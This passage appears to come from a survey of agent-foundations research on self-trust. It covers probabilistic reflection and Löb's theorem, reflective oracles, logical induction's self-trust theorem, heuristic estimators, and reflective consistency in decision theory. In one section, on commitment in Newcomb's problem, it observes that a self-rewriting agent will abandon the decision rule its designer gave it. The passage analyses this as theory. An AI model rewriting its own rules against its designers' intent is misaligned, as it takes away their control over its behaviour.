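Something close to the soundness schema then holds. For every φ, the reasoner assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to "if φ has probability at least 0.9, then φ". If P(φ) is below 0.9, the reasoner is certain of the conditional for the reason just given. If P(φ) is at least 0.9, the conditional is at least as probable as φ. The same argument works for 0.999 or any other threshold.

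A1 could use this for one action at a time. If A0 has the same P, then for each action b, A1 assigns probability at least 0.999 to "if A0 assigns Safe(b) probability at least 0.999, then Safe(b)". But A1 has to approve every action A0 will choose, whatever those turn out to be. A million conditionals that are each 99.9% probable may be very unlikely to all be true, and A0 might tend to choose the actions for which its confidence is misplaced. A1 therefore needs a general statement about P.

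Losing Löb's theorem also has a disadvantage, because in arithmetic the theorem settled Henkin's question about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann (2014) began by trying to prove a probabilistic version in order to analyse a similar sentence, the truth-teller, such as "this sentence has probability above one half". A reasoner can consistently give this sentence probability 1, since it is then certain that the probability is above one half, which is what the sentence says. It can just as consistently give the sentence probability 0 and be certain that it is false. The reflection principle favours neither answer.

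FairBot's cooperation with its copy also depended on Löb's theorem. A LessWrong page on *Löb's theorem* mentions a possible substitute, Payor's lemma, which states that if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. To prove the lemma, start with the tautology φ → (□φ → φ). By D1 and D2, T proves □φ → □(□φ → φ). Combined with the lemma's assumption, this gives □φ → φ. By D1, T then proves □(□φ → φ), and applying the assumption again gives φ. The proof never uses D3, the condition behind the step that fails for probabilities, so a probabilistic version may be possible. Such a version would help agents cooperate as FairBot does, but it would not give A1 the general trust it needs.

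### What the reasoner cannot believe about itself

The reflection principle is true of the reasoner, but the reasoner can't be certain of it in general. Suppose it were certain both of the principle and of its own coherence. It is already certain that U has probability below 1. By the principle, it would also be certain that it is certain of this. But "U has probability below 1" is U itself, so the reasoner would be certain that U has probability 1, which contradicts its certainty that U has probability below 1.

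Lowering the reasoner's confidence in the principle doesn't help. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the reasoner must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. The reasoner is therefore certain that the general fact A1 would want to rely on is false.

Philosophers who write axioms for degrees of belief have met the same difficulty. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a minimal system becomes inconsistent when it gains the axiom that if φ has probability 1, then "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. The proof uses a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself does not have probability 1, and the rule that anything the system proves, including consequences of the new axiom, has probability 1. According to the paper, the axiom might still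 be true of some reasoner for every φ. The contradiction arises only when the reasoner must also be certain of the axiom.

Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* assigns some sentences only the range from 0 to 1 instead of a precise probability. It uses a separate truth predicate to state principles of self-knowledge. This prevents the paradoxical sentences from causing contradictions, but an agent cannot use a range from 0 to 1 to decide how to act. MIRI had made a similar complaint about undefined truth values.

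The reasoner's tiny errors also affect what it believes about numbers. It is certain that 1 − P(U) is greater than 0, and PA's usual account of fractions then implies that 1/n is smaller than this gap for some whole number n. But for each ordinary number n, the reasoner is certain that the gap is smaller than 1/n, so it must believe in a number larger than all the ordinary ones. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves more generally that every coherent P satisfying the reflection principle gives weight only to nonstandard models. Herreshoff's theories T–n had the same defect.

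A designer might prefer to fix the meaning of arithmetic by the standard model. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers such a framework, due to Gaifman and Snir, and shows that Tarski's theorem applies to it in full. If P gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0, a definition of P in arithmetic would also define arithmetical truth, so no such definition exists. The framework responds by defining P only on empirical sentences, so the reasoner has no definable P for sentences about proofs, programs or its own design.

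Very small errors also matter in decisions, because an agent may have to divide by them. If the agent in the earlier example, which can take a $5 or a $10 bill, is certain it will take the $5, it values the $10 by dividing the probability of "I take the $10 and get $10" by the probability of "I take the $10". Both are 0, but the agent may believe that they are tiny positive numbers, and the ratio of such numbers can be anything. The reflection principle therefore allows it to conclude that the $10 bill is worthless.

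### Reflective oracles

The same idea applies to programs. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with a game called Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have access to each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If the first is going to choose heads, the second will choose tails, so the first will choose tails after all. If each program instead tries to run the other, neither ever finishes.

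An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary device that answers questions no program may be able to answer. An oracle that determines whether ordinary programs halt doesn't help here, because it can't in general predict programs that consult the oracle themselves. A reflective oracle can. The machines that use it may toss coins, and they may ask it:

is the probability that machine M returns 1 greater than p?

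M may be any machine with access to the same oracle, including the one that asks. If the probability is above p, the oracle always answers yes. If it is below p, it always answers no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (The basic definition covers machines that are sure to halt with 0 or 1, and an extended one covers the rest.)

A machine can try to contradict the oracle by asking whether it will return 1 with probability above one half and then doing the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always return 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle may answer at random. Random answers at the boundary avoid the contradiction, as the open interval did for the 30% sentence.

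Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, again using the fixed-point theorem. A guess now specifies how often the oracle answers yes to each question and how often each machine returns 1. The reply to a guess corrects the oracle's answers to fit the machines' behaviour, and uses the oracle's answers to work out the machines' behaviour one step of computation at a time. In a fixed point, the oracle's answers and the machines' behaviour agree.

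An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine E that returns 1 with probability ½ + ½(value of action 1 − value of action 0), which is 0.375, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. If the two actions had equal value, the probability would be ½, and either answer would be acceptable.

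E finds the value of an action by running a program for the whole world with that action substituted for the agent's choice, so the agent doesn't have to divide by the probability of an action it won't take. The world program may contain other agents of the same kind. Each agent makes a single call to the oracle about its own machine, which avoids endless simulation.

In Matching Pennies, both agents then choose heads with probability one half. If the first were more likely to choose heads, the second would be certain to choose tails, which would make the first certain to choose tails too. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it.

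This meets the naturalistic principle better than the proof-based agents did. The agent doesn't need a list of the other players, because they are part of its surroundings, just as rocks and clouds are. It does less well on the Vingean principle. A1 can learn from the oracle how likely building A0 is to lead to the goal, but only because the oracle's answer already takes into account everything A0 will do. A0 has the same oracle, so it can't discover anything that A1 could not have asked about.

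### Agents that predict themselves

Later work has brought the oracle closer to computation. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to solve a problem that Kalai and Lehrer posed in game theory. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains a player's best response whenever the player expects the others to use strategies from that class.

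The solution is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that approaches the right value, but in general nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. The estimates might be 0.6, then 0.31, then 0.3002, and later move away from 0.3. Wyeth and colleagues show that there are limit-computable strategies with which agents come ever closer to best responses to one another, even if they begin without knowing the game or that there are other players. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts on it for a while before picking again.

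Wyeth and colleagues also apply the method to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. An ordinary planner chooses its next action assuming it will make the best choices afterwards. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it will actually do afterwards and chooses the best next action given that prediction. Its beliefs about itself are sound only if its real strategy is among those it considers possible. Earlier work assumed this without constructing a class of strategies for which it is true, and a reflective oracle makes it possible to construct one. The argument that Self-AIXI approaches optimal behaviour still has gaps, one of which is that it relies on a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any combination of strategies and environments.

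When several agents interact, the result depends on all of them using the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and when a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify assuming a shared oracle for separate players, though they think it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption is more natural for an agent predicting itself, since it can use one oracle for everything.

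*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the boundary between agent and environment. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The paper replaces the reflective oracle with a "reflective universal inductor", an oracle that answers questions about one particular predictor. This predictor averages over all the machines that can consult the oracle, giving more weight to simpler ones, so its predictions take account of agents that use the same predictor. Like the earlier oracles, the inductor refers to itself, so its existence has to be proved, and the paper gives a proof.

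If a machine might run forever without an answer, a reflective oracle can assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. The new oracle corrects this by leaving that probability unassigned, but it requires all agents to start with the same prior beliefs and limits how many times each can consult it per action. The agents can therefore plan a fixed number of steps ahead, but not optimally for an unlimited future.

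Self-prediction can change what an agent does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same program, Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect, because each considers what its action would cause while the other's choice stays fixed. The newer kind of agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, so it cooperates if it is sure that they will act alike.

All this concerns accurate prediction, which is different from trust. Someone on a diet may correctly predict that she will eat cake tonight and wish she could prevent it. Similarly, Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions, and it may predict that it will choose badly.

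### From the principle to a working agent

A designer could build neither the 2013 construction nor the reflective oracle. No program can compute a coherent P for PA, even roughly. A program that gave every P(φ) to within a quarter would separate the sentences PA proves, which have probability 1, from those PA refutes, which have probability 0. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for all such sentences.

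A reflective oracle that covers only a finite set of questions is easier to obtain than a full one. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn such a set into an ordinary game, provided that each machine asks only questions from the set and calls the oracle at most B times. Any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of the game yields correct answers. With n questions, the game needs n(2B + 1) players, so 10 questions and 3 calls per machine require 70 players. An agent could in principle settle a small, fixed set of questions about itself this way, but the method doesn't cover a successor that is free to ask new questions.

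Christiano and his co-authors also had no design for an agent that uses the reflection principle to approve a successor. They had shown that a reasoner can have nearly exact beliefs about each of its own probabilities, which Tarski's theorem had seemed to rule out. A1 would still need a rule for acting on those beliefs, and under the obvious rule it would rely on the principle in general, which it is certain is false. Both constructions also allow a series of agents to put off a task forever. Logical inductors, which came later, are computable, and their probabilities start out poor and improve as they calculate.

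## The view that a reasoner can learn to trust its later beliefs

For a reasoner whose probabilities improve as it calculates, self-trust means trusting its later beliefs more than its current ones. A student halfway through a long sum, for example, trusts the answer she will have in an hour more than the guess she has now. On this view, a machine could learn such trust from experience, without proving that its reasoning is sound.

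*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is the main work on this view. A later survey, *Math for AI safety* (2026), introduces logical induction through a limitation of FairBot, which learns nothing if it finds no proof within its search limit. An agent with no proof yet may still need to know how likely a sentence is to be true, and the survey presents logical induction as one way to assign such probabilities.

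### Uncertainty about what follows from what one knows

A person can be unsure what a computer will print because she doesn't know its input, which may depend on a coin toss she didn't see. She can also be unsure even if she knows the program and the input, because she hasn't had time to work out the result. For example, if the program determines whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, she can find out by calculating, without observing anything more. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty.

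Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a mathematical fact, such as a digit that hasn't been calculated yet. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 7", because logic counts a conditional with a true conclusion as true. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A more useful reasoner would give 7 a probability of 10% until it found a way to calculate the digit.

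### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence as an asset. A share of φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the price Pₙ(φ) is 0.7, anyone may buy or sell a share of φ for 70 cents on day n, and the reasoner's probability for φ on that day is 70%. A "day" is a stage of the calculation, and later days may take longer. A separate program publishes theorems of a theory T. For example, if T is PA, the program might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters by day n.

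A trader is a rule that produces orders each day from all the prices so far, including that day's. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in an order.

We have to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true, so we calculate a value for every way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the published theorems under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the prices if its losses across these labellings never exceed some fixed amount but its gains grow without limit.

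A series of prices meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A computable series that meets the criterion is a logical inductor over T.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 by then. From that day on, every 50-cent share it buys is certain to pay $1, so its gains grow without limit and the prices fail the criterion.

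A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither half, and shares in φ and ψ cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten of each cost $5, but once "φ or ψ" has been proved, they are worth at least $10, because every labelling then makes at least one of the two sentences true. Weaver's machine M could not act on a disjunction when it could prove neither half, but a trader can force the prices to reflect one.

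The criterion relaxes a test of rational belief that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to support probability theory. The test requires that no set of bets can guarantee the reasoner a loss. A limited reasoner can't pass it, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem can always beat the reasoner. The criterion considers only bookmakers with limited computing time, and it allows them to win a limited amount.

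### How the algorithm finds the prices

The algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders and combines them into a single firm, adding another each day. Each trader appears in many copies, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and a copy shrinks its orders if they could lose more than its budget. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 1/2^(k+b), so the copies together can't lose more than $2. If any trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies could too, and the firm would gain without limit.

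The algorithm then looks for prices at which the firm's orders for day n gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true. Over all days, the firm gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... = 1 dollar. So the firm doesn't exploit the prices, and neither does any efficiently computable trader.

As in the 2013 construction, a fixed-point theorem shows that such prices exist. The proof adjusts any set of prices by raising each one by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these by trying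 lists of fractions one after another.

For example, suppose that at price p one trader's weighted order for φ is 4 − 5p shares and another's is 1 − 2.5p. Alone, the first would set the price at 80 cents and the second at 40. Together they order 5 − 7.5p shares, so the price settles at about 67 cents.

### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain more than 20 cents each time. The limits are coherent probabilities, and every theorem's limit is 1.

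The prices also come to reflect patterns before proofs are found. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the theorems' proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

A logical inductor could therefore rely on an assistant like M's without fetching every proof. If the assistant reports only theorems and names them quickly, a trader who buys whenever a reported sentence costs less than 95 cents gains at least 5 cents each time, so the prices must rise. If T proves or refutes each reported sentence, a tenth of the reports are false, and no efficient trader can detect a pattern in the errors, the prices approach 90 cents instead.

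For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic (PA) assigns a probability on day n to the claim that no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from PA, and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability for "PA is consistent" approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes that sentence. So the inductor doesn't approach certainty in every general statement as it verifies more and more of the instances. No computable method can do that and also have coherent limiting probabilities.

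### Beliefs about its own prices

The prices come from a program, so T can describe them, and there are sentences about what a price will be. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be any quickly written series of sentences, and let a and b be two probabilities. For small margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are small errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that:

- if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
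- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the interval from a to b by at least δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

The inductor learns what its own current probabilities are, except very close to the endpoints. Suppose δₙ is 0.01, εₙ is 0.02 and the interval runs from 60 to 80 cents. If the price of φₙ is 70 cents, the inductor assigns at least 98% probability to the price being in the interval. If the price is 85 cents, it assigns at most 2%. The 2013 reflection principle gave complete certainty but covered only the first case.

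Self-referring sentences cause no contradiction. Let χₙ be true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) is below 0.8. Then Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 0.8 as n grows. To see why, treat Pₙ(χₙ) as the price of a share that pays $1 if χₙ is true. If the price kept falling to 75 cents, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader could profit by buying. If it kept rising to 85 cents, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling. The price therefore settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit by guessing whether it is below 80 cents. Each χₙ is still either true or false, and anyone with enough time can calculate which.

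### Deferring to a later belief

Let f(n) be a day later than n, and let Eₙ(X) be the inductor's expected value, on day n, for a quantity X. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to 0 as n grows. In words, today's probability is already the average of the probabilities the inductor expects to have later. The same holds for expected values of other quantities.

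Suppose φ is the sentence "this control program never opens both valves in its first trillion steps". On day n, the inductor assigns a 1 in 4 chance that its probability for φ will have risen to 96% by day f(n), and a 3 in 4 chance that it will have fallen to 20%. Its probability today should be about the average of these, ¼ × 96% + ¾ × 20% = 39%. If it were 50%, the inductor would expect it to fall and would have no reason to wait before lowering it.

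The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor would believe today if it learned only that it was going to be confident. Roughly,

Pₙ(φₙ, given that P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ≥ p.

In the example, suppose p is 95% and the inductor gives φ only 39% today. If it learned that its later probability would be above 95%, it would raise today's probability to at least 95%, without knowing what it would discover in the meantime. This satisfies the Vingean principle as applied to beliefs.

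A trader could profit if the inductor did not defer in this way. Let C be the sentence "the price of φ on day f(n) will be above 95 cents". A share of C costs 25 cents today. Suppose a share of "φ and C" costs only 15 cents, which means the inductor gives φ a probability of only 60% if C is true. The trader does the following.

1. Today it buys one share of "φ and C" for 15 cents and sells 0.95 of a share of C for 23.75 cents. It now has 8.75 cents.
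2. If C turns out false, both kinds of share are worthless, and the trader keeps the 8.75 cents.
3. If C turns out true, the trader owes 95 cents on the shares of C it sold. But its share of "φ and C" now pays exactly when φ is true, so it can sell a share of φ and use the other share to cover it. At a price of 96 cents, it ends up with 9.75 cents.

The trader gains either way. By repeating this with new sentences, and waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, it could gain without limit at bounded risk. The price of "φ and C" must therefore rise to at least about 23.75 cents, 95% of the price of C.

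This trade illustrates the theorem but doesn't prove it, because a trader with continuous orders can't switch from one action to another at exactly 95 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues instead derive the theorem from their results about expected values, and they replace C with a gradual weight wₙ. The weight is 0 if the later price is at most pₙ and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, and it rises evenly in between. The exact statement is

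Eₙ(φₙ × wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ),

where φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to 0. Dividing by Eₙ(wₙ) gives the rough version. If the inductor thinks it very unlikely that it will become confident, however, Eₙ(wₙ) is close to 0, and even a tiny shortfall can make the result of the division meaningless.

The gradual weight also allows for cases where deferring would be a mistake. Suppose φₙ is the sentence "my probability for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50%". If the inductor learned that its later probability would be 50% or more, it should conclude that φₙ is false. A theorem with a sharp threshold would require it to believe φₙ anyway.

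MIRI takes the self-trust result as formal support for the intuition that real agents can often be fairly confident in their future reasoning, despite Gödel's theorems. The self-trust condition has the same form as Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle for a person's degrees of belief.

### Why Löb's theorem does not contradict this

A logical inductor over PA has no axioms beyond those of PA, and PA still proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ. The inductor's self-trust is an inequality between prices, so it never has to assert that everything it comes to believe is true.

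Löb's proof used a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". The corresponding sentence here is "if this sentence's price today is at least 80 cents, then φ". If φ is 0 = 1, the sentence is true exactly when its price is below 80 cents, so it is χₙ again. L led to a proof of φ, but here the sentence's price approaches 80 cents and the price of 0 = 1 approaches 0.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) claim in a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". The trust is strong because it covers every series of sentences that a program can write quickly. But the theorems about this trust assume that T is consistent, and an inductor over PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent.

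This trust solves a problem that the 2013 reasoner left open. A1 could trust A0's confidence about each individual action but not about whichever action A0 would choose. Suppose A0 is the same inductor on a later day, with a fixed rule for choosing actions. Let φₙ be the sentence "the action A0 chooses on day f(n) is safe". A1 can apply the self-trust theorem to this single sentence. If A1 learns that A0 will be more than 99% sure of φₙ, A1 can be about 99% sure of it too, without knowing which action A0 will choose.

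Unlike a proof, however, this leaves a small risk with each decision, and over a long series of decisions the risk adds up.

### How much the guarantees are worth in practice

All these results describe what happens as n grows without limit. A1 can't use them to determine whether its self-trust is justified on day 1,000, or for a particular sentence that fits no pattern already reflected in the prices.

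The logical induction criterion allows almost any early prices. Suppose someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with 50 cents for every sentence, including 0 = 1. The altered prices would still meet the criterion, because a trader could win only a limited amount in that time and the later prices would be as hard to exploit as before.

No program can calculate how long to wait for every sentence. Suppose a program could name, for any φ and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if φ were a theorem. We could then search for a proof of φ and simultaneously for a day on which the price was too low for a theorem. One of the searches would always succeed, because if φ has no proof, its price stays a definite distance below $1 in the long run. The program would therefore let us decide for every sentence whether PA proves it, which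 is impossible.

As a defender can point out, this limit applies to every logical inductor over such a theory, so a better algorithm could not remove it. But someone who has to decide when to start relying on the machine would still need more than the criterion provides, namely guarantees about particular kinds of sentence within a known time.

The algorithm is also far too slow to run. To test a single list of prices, it may have to consider every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false, and 100 sentences allow about 10³⁰ labellings. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as an account of good reasoning in principle, like Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is not computable, but its basic method of consulting many experts and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in practical statistics. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical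 induction will lead to useful methods in the same way.

### Estimates that cannot predict their own errors

A logical inductor sets prices for all sentences together, and its user can't give it an argument and see what difference it makes. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a heuristic estimator that would allow this. The estimator takes a mathematical expression and any number of arguments and, unlike a proof checker, always returns a best guess, which more arguments may change.

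The arguments often rely on a presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Near 10,000, roughly one number in ten is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both are true for about one x in a hundred. The same reasoning gives one in a hundred for x and x + 1, until someone notices that one of them is always even and so not prime. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, including respect for proofs, but knew of no estimator that had them all.

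*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. An estimator with no information about the digits assigns each the average value of 4.5, so its estimate of the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it is 78, the correct sum.

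Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The iterated-estimation condition is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The estimator's prediction of its estimate after seeing more arguments must equal its current estimate. Before it sees the proof about √101, it predicts that the proof will change its estimate to 85.5 plus some digit. These possible estimates average 90, which is its current estimate.

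A second condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator detect no connection between its error on one quantity and its estimates of others. If it detected that its estimate of Y was usually too low when its estimate of X was high, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of its estimate of X.

Iterated estimation has the same form as the inductor's rule about later expectations, but it must hold exactly, for every set of arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule it out. If Y is 1 when φ is true and 0 when φ is false, the condition can hold whether the estimate of Y is 0.3 or 1, so it doesn't force the estimator to accept φ. But this doesn't show that an estimator can meet the condition along with the other requirements.

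An estimator could also satisfy the condition by recognising any question about its own later estimate and returning its present one. This would not be real self-trust, since the answer would not depend on how well the estimator handles new arguments. To answer without this trick, the estimator would have to analyse its own program, which may be very complicated.

Because of these two difficulties, Christiano and colleagues also study a test that doesn't depend on the estimator's output about itself. An estimator is accurate if its errors average zero over a known range of problems and are unrelated to certain simple predictors. They show that accuracy can be very hard to achieve. For the expected product of random quantities that follow a joint bell curve, computing an accurate linear estimator is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a large logical puzzle. Approximate accuracy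 is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors.

### Trusting a belief and trusting an action

Even if A1 trusted A0's beliefs completely, it would not know whether to build A0. Suppose both agents agree that opening the second valve will flood the plant. If A0 has a different goal, or a poor rule for turning beliefs into choices, it may open the valve anyway. A logical inductor has no goal and no rule for choosing actions. It also can't choose what to think about, so nobody can direct it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture or on the safety of one valve.

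The self-trust theorem also assumes that the later beliefs come from the same program, running as designed. In the theorem, P_f(n)(φ) is the price the program calculates for day f(n). If someone tampers with A0's memory before then, the machine may report a different number, and the theorem gives A1 no reason to defer to that number.

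## The view that self-trust means having no reason to change oneself

Demski and colleagues propose that one decision-maker trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. Shared beliefs are not enough for this kind of trust, because an agent may share all of another's beliefs and still want to alter the other before it acts. Self-trust applies the same test to an agent and its later self. For example, an agent trusts its evening self if it could rewire that self in the morning but sees nothing to gain from doing so. Whether an agent trusts another may depend on which modifications are available, so a claim of trust has to specify them.

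This definition doesn't refer to proof or truth, so it doesn't require the soundness schema. Armstrong had noted that Löb's theorem fails for probabilities, but he did not show that any agent would approve its successor. Demski and colleagues try to show this for agents that maximise expected utility.

The same definition applies to trust between different agents. A person may consider whether to leave a machine as it is, or a machine whether to interfere with a person who has come to modify it. Demski and colleagues hope their theorems will eventually help with such cases, but say the theorems are still far from being practical guidance.

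### A rule that its own user would replace

Some well-known decision rules fail the test. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a perfect record has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

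An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects. Its choice can't change what is in the boxes, and both boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the opaque one, so it takes both and finds the opaque one empty. An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. It takes only the opaque box and gets $1 million.

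Suppose the causal agent learns about the game a day before the prediction and can rewrite its own decision rule. If it keeps the rule, the predictor will expect it to take both boxes, and the agent will get $1,000. If it adds an exception, "in Newcomb's problem, take only the opaque box", the predictor will see this and put the million in that box. Because the rewrite comes before the prediction, it causally affects what is in the box, so by its own rule, the agent should make the change.

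*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes she had a different one. The decision-theoretic sense of the term comes from this paper. It extends the older idea of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent plans one thing but prefers another when the time comes. An agent can be reflectively inconsistent even if it can't rewrite itself. An example is a person who expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and regrets in advance being that kind of person.

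Evidential decision theory fails in another of Yudkowsky's examples, Newcomb's Soda. Each participant in a study drinks one of two sodas, chosen at random. One soda creates an unnoticed desire for chocolate ice cream, and those who drink it later receive $1,000,000. The other creates a desire for vanilla and brings no reward. Participants then choose an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavor had drunk the soda that creates a desire for it.

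When the evidential agent has to choose, chocolate is worth 90% of a million dollars, or $900,000. Vanilla is worth 10% of a million plus $1,000, or $101,000, so the agent eats chocolate. But if it could commit itself before drinking, its commitment would not be evidence about which soda it was going to get. Chocolate would then be worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, so it would commit to vanilla and would pay to prevent itself from choosing chocolate later.

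Failing the test does not always count against a rule. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence that can read the agent's thoughts threatens to kill her daughter unless she chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. If she could rewrite her own code to choose that way, she would be right to do so, whatever rule she had before. Yudkowsky therefore restricts the test to fair problems, where doing worse than others counts against the agent's rationality. The Alphabetical Box is unfair because the outcome depends on how the agent thinks, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards anyone who is going to take one box, however they reach that choice.

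Defenders of causal decision theory don't accept that this makes Newcomb's problem fair. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Wolfgang Schwarz argues similarly in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a version where both boxes are transparent. Taking both is then certain to yield $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that an agent should commit to taking one box if it can do so before the prediction. But he thinks such a commitment turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan rather than making a decision. A few causal theorists reject the usual answer of taking both boxes. Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that they should take one, because a better model of the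 situation includes how the agent's beliefs and desires cause its action.

Schwarz concedes, in discussing commitment, that a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem and can rewrite itself will stop being one, whether or not the rule it abandons was rational. So someone who builds such an agent can't assume it will keep the rule they gave it.

But passing the test proves little by itself. Yudkowsky describes a causal agent so proud of its clear thinking that no sum of money could persuade it to change. This agent is reflectively consistent, but only because it values following its rule as an end in itself.

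### Choosing as one would have committed to choose

Both rules fail because the agent would sometimes like to bind its later self. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a rule, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT), under which the agent already acts as it would have bound itself to act. The agent does what it would have wanted to do in its present situation, judged from the beliefs it had before observing anything.

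The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

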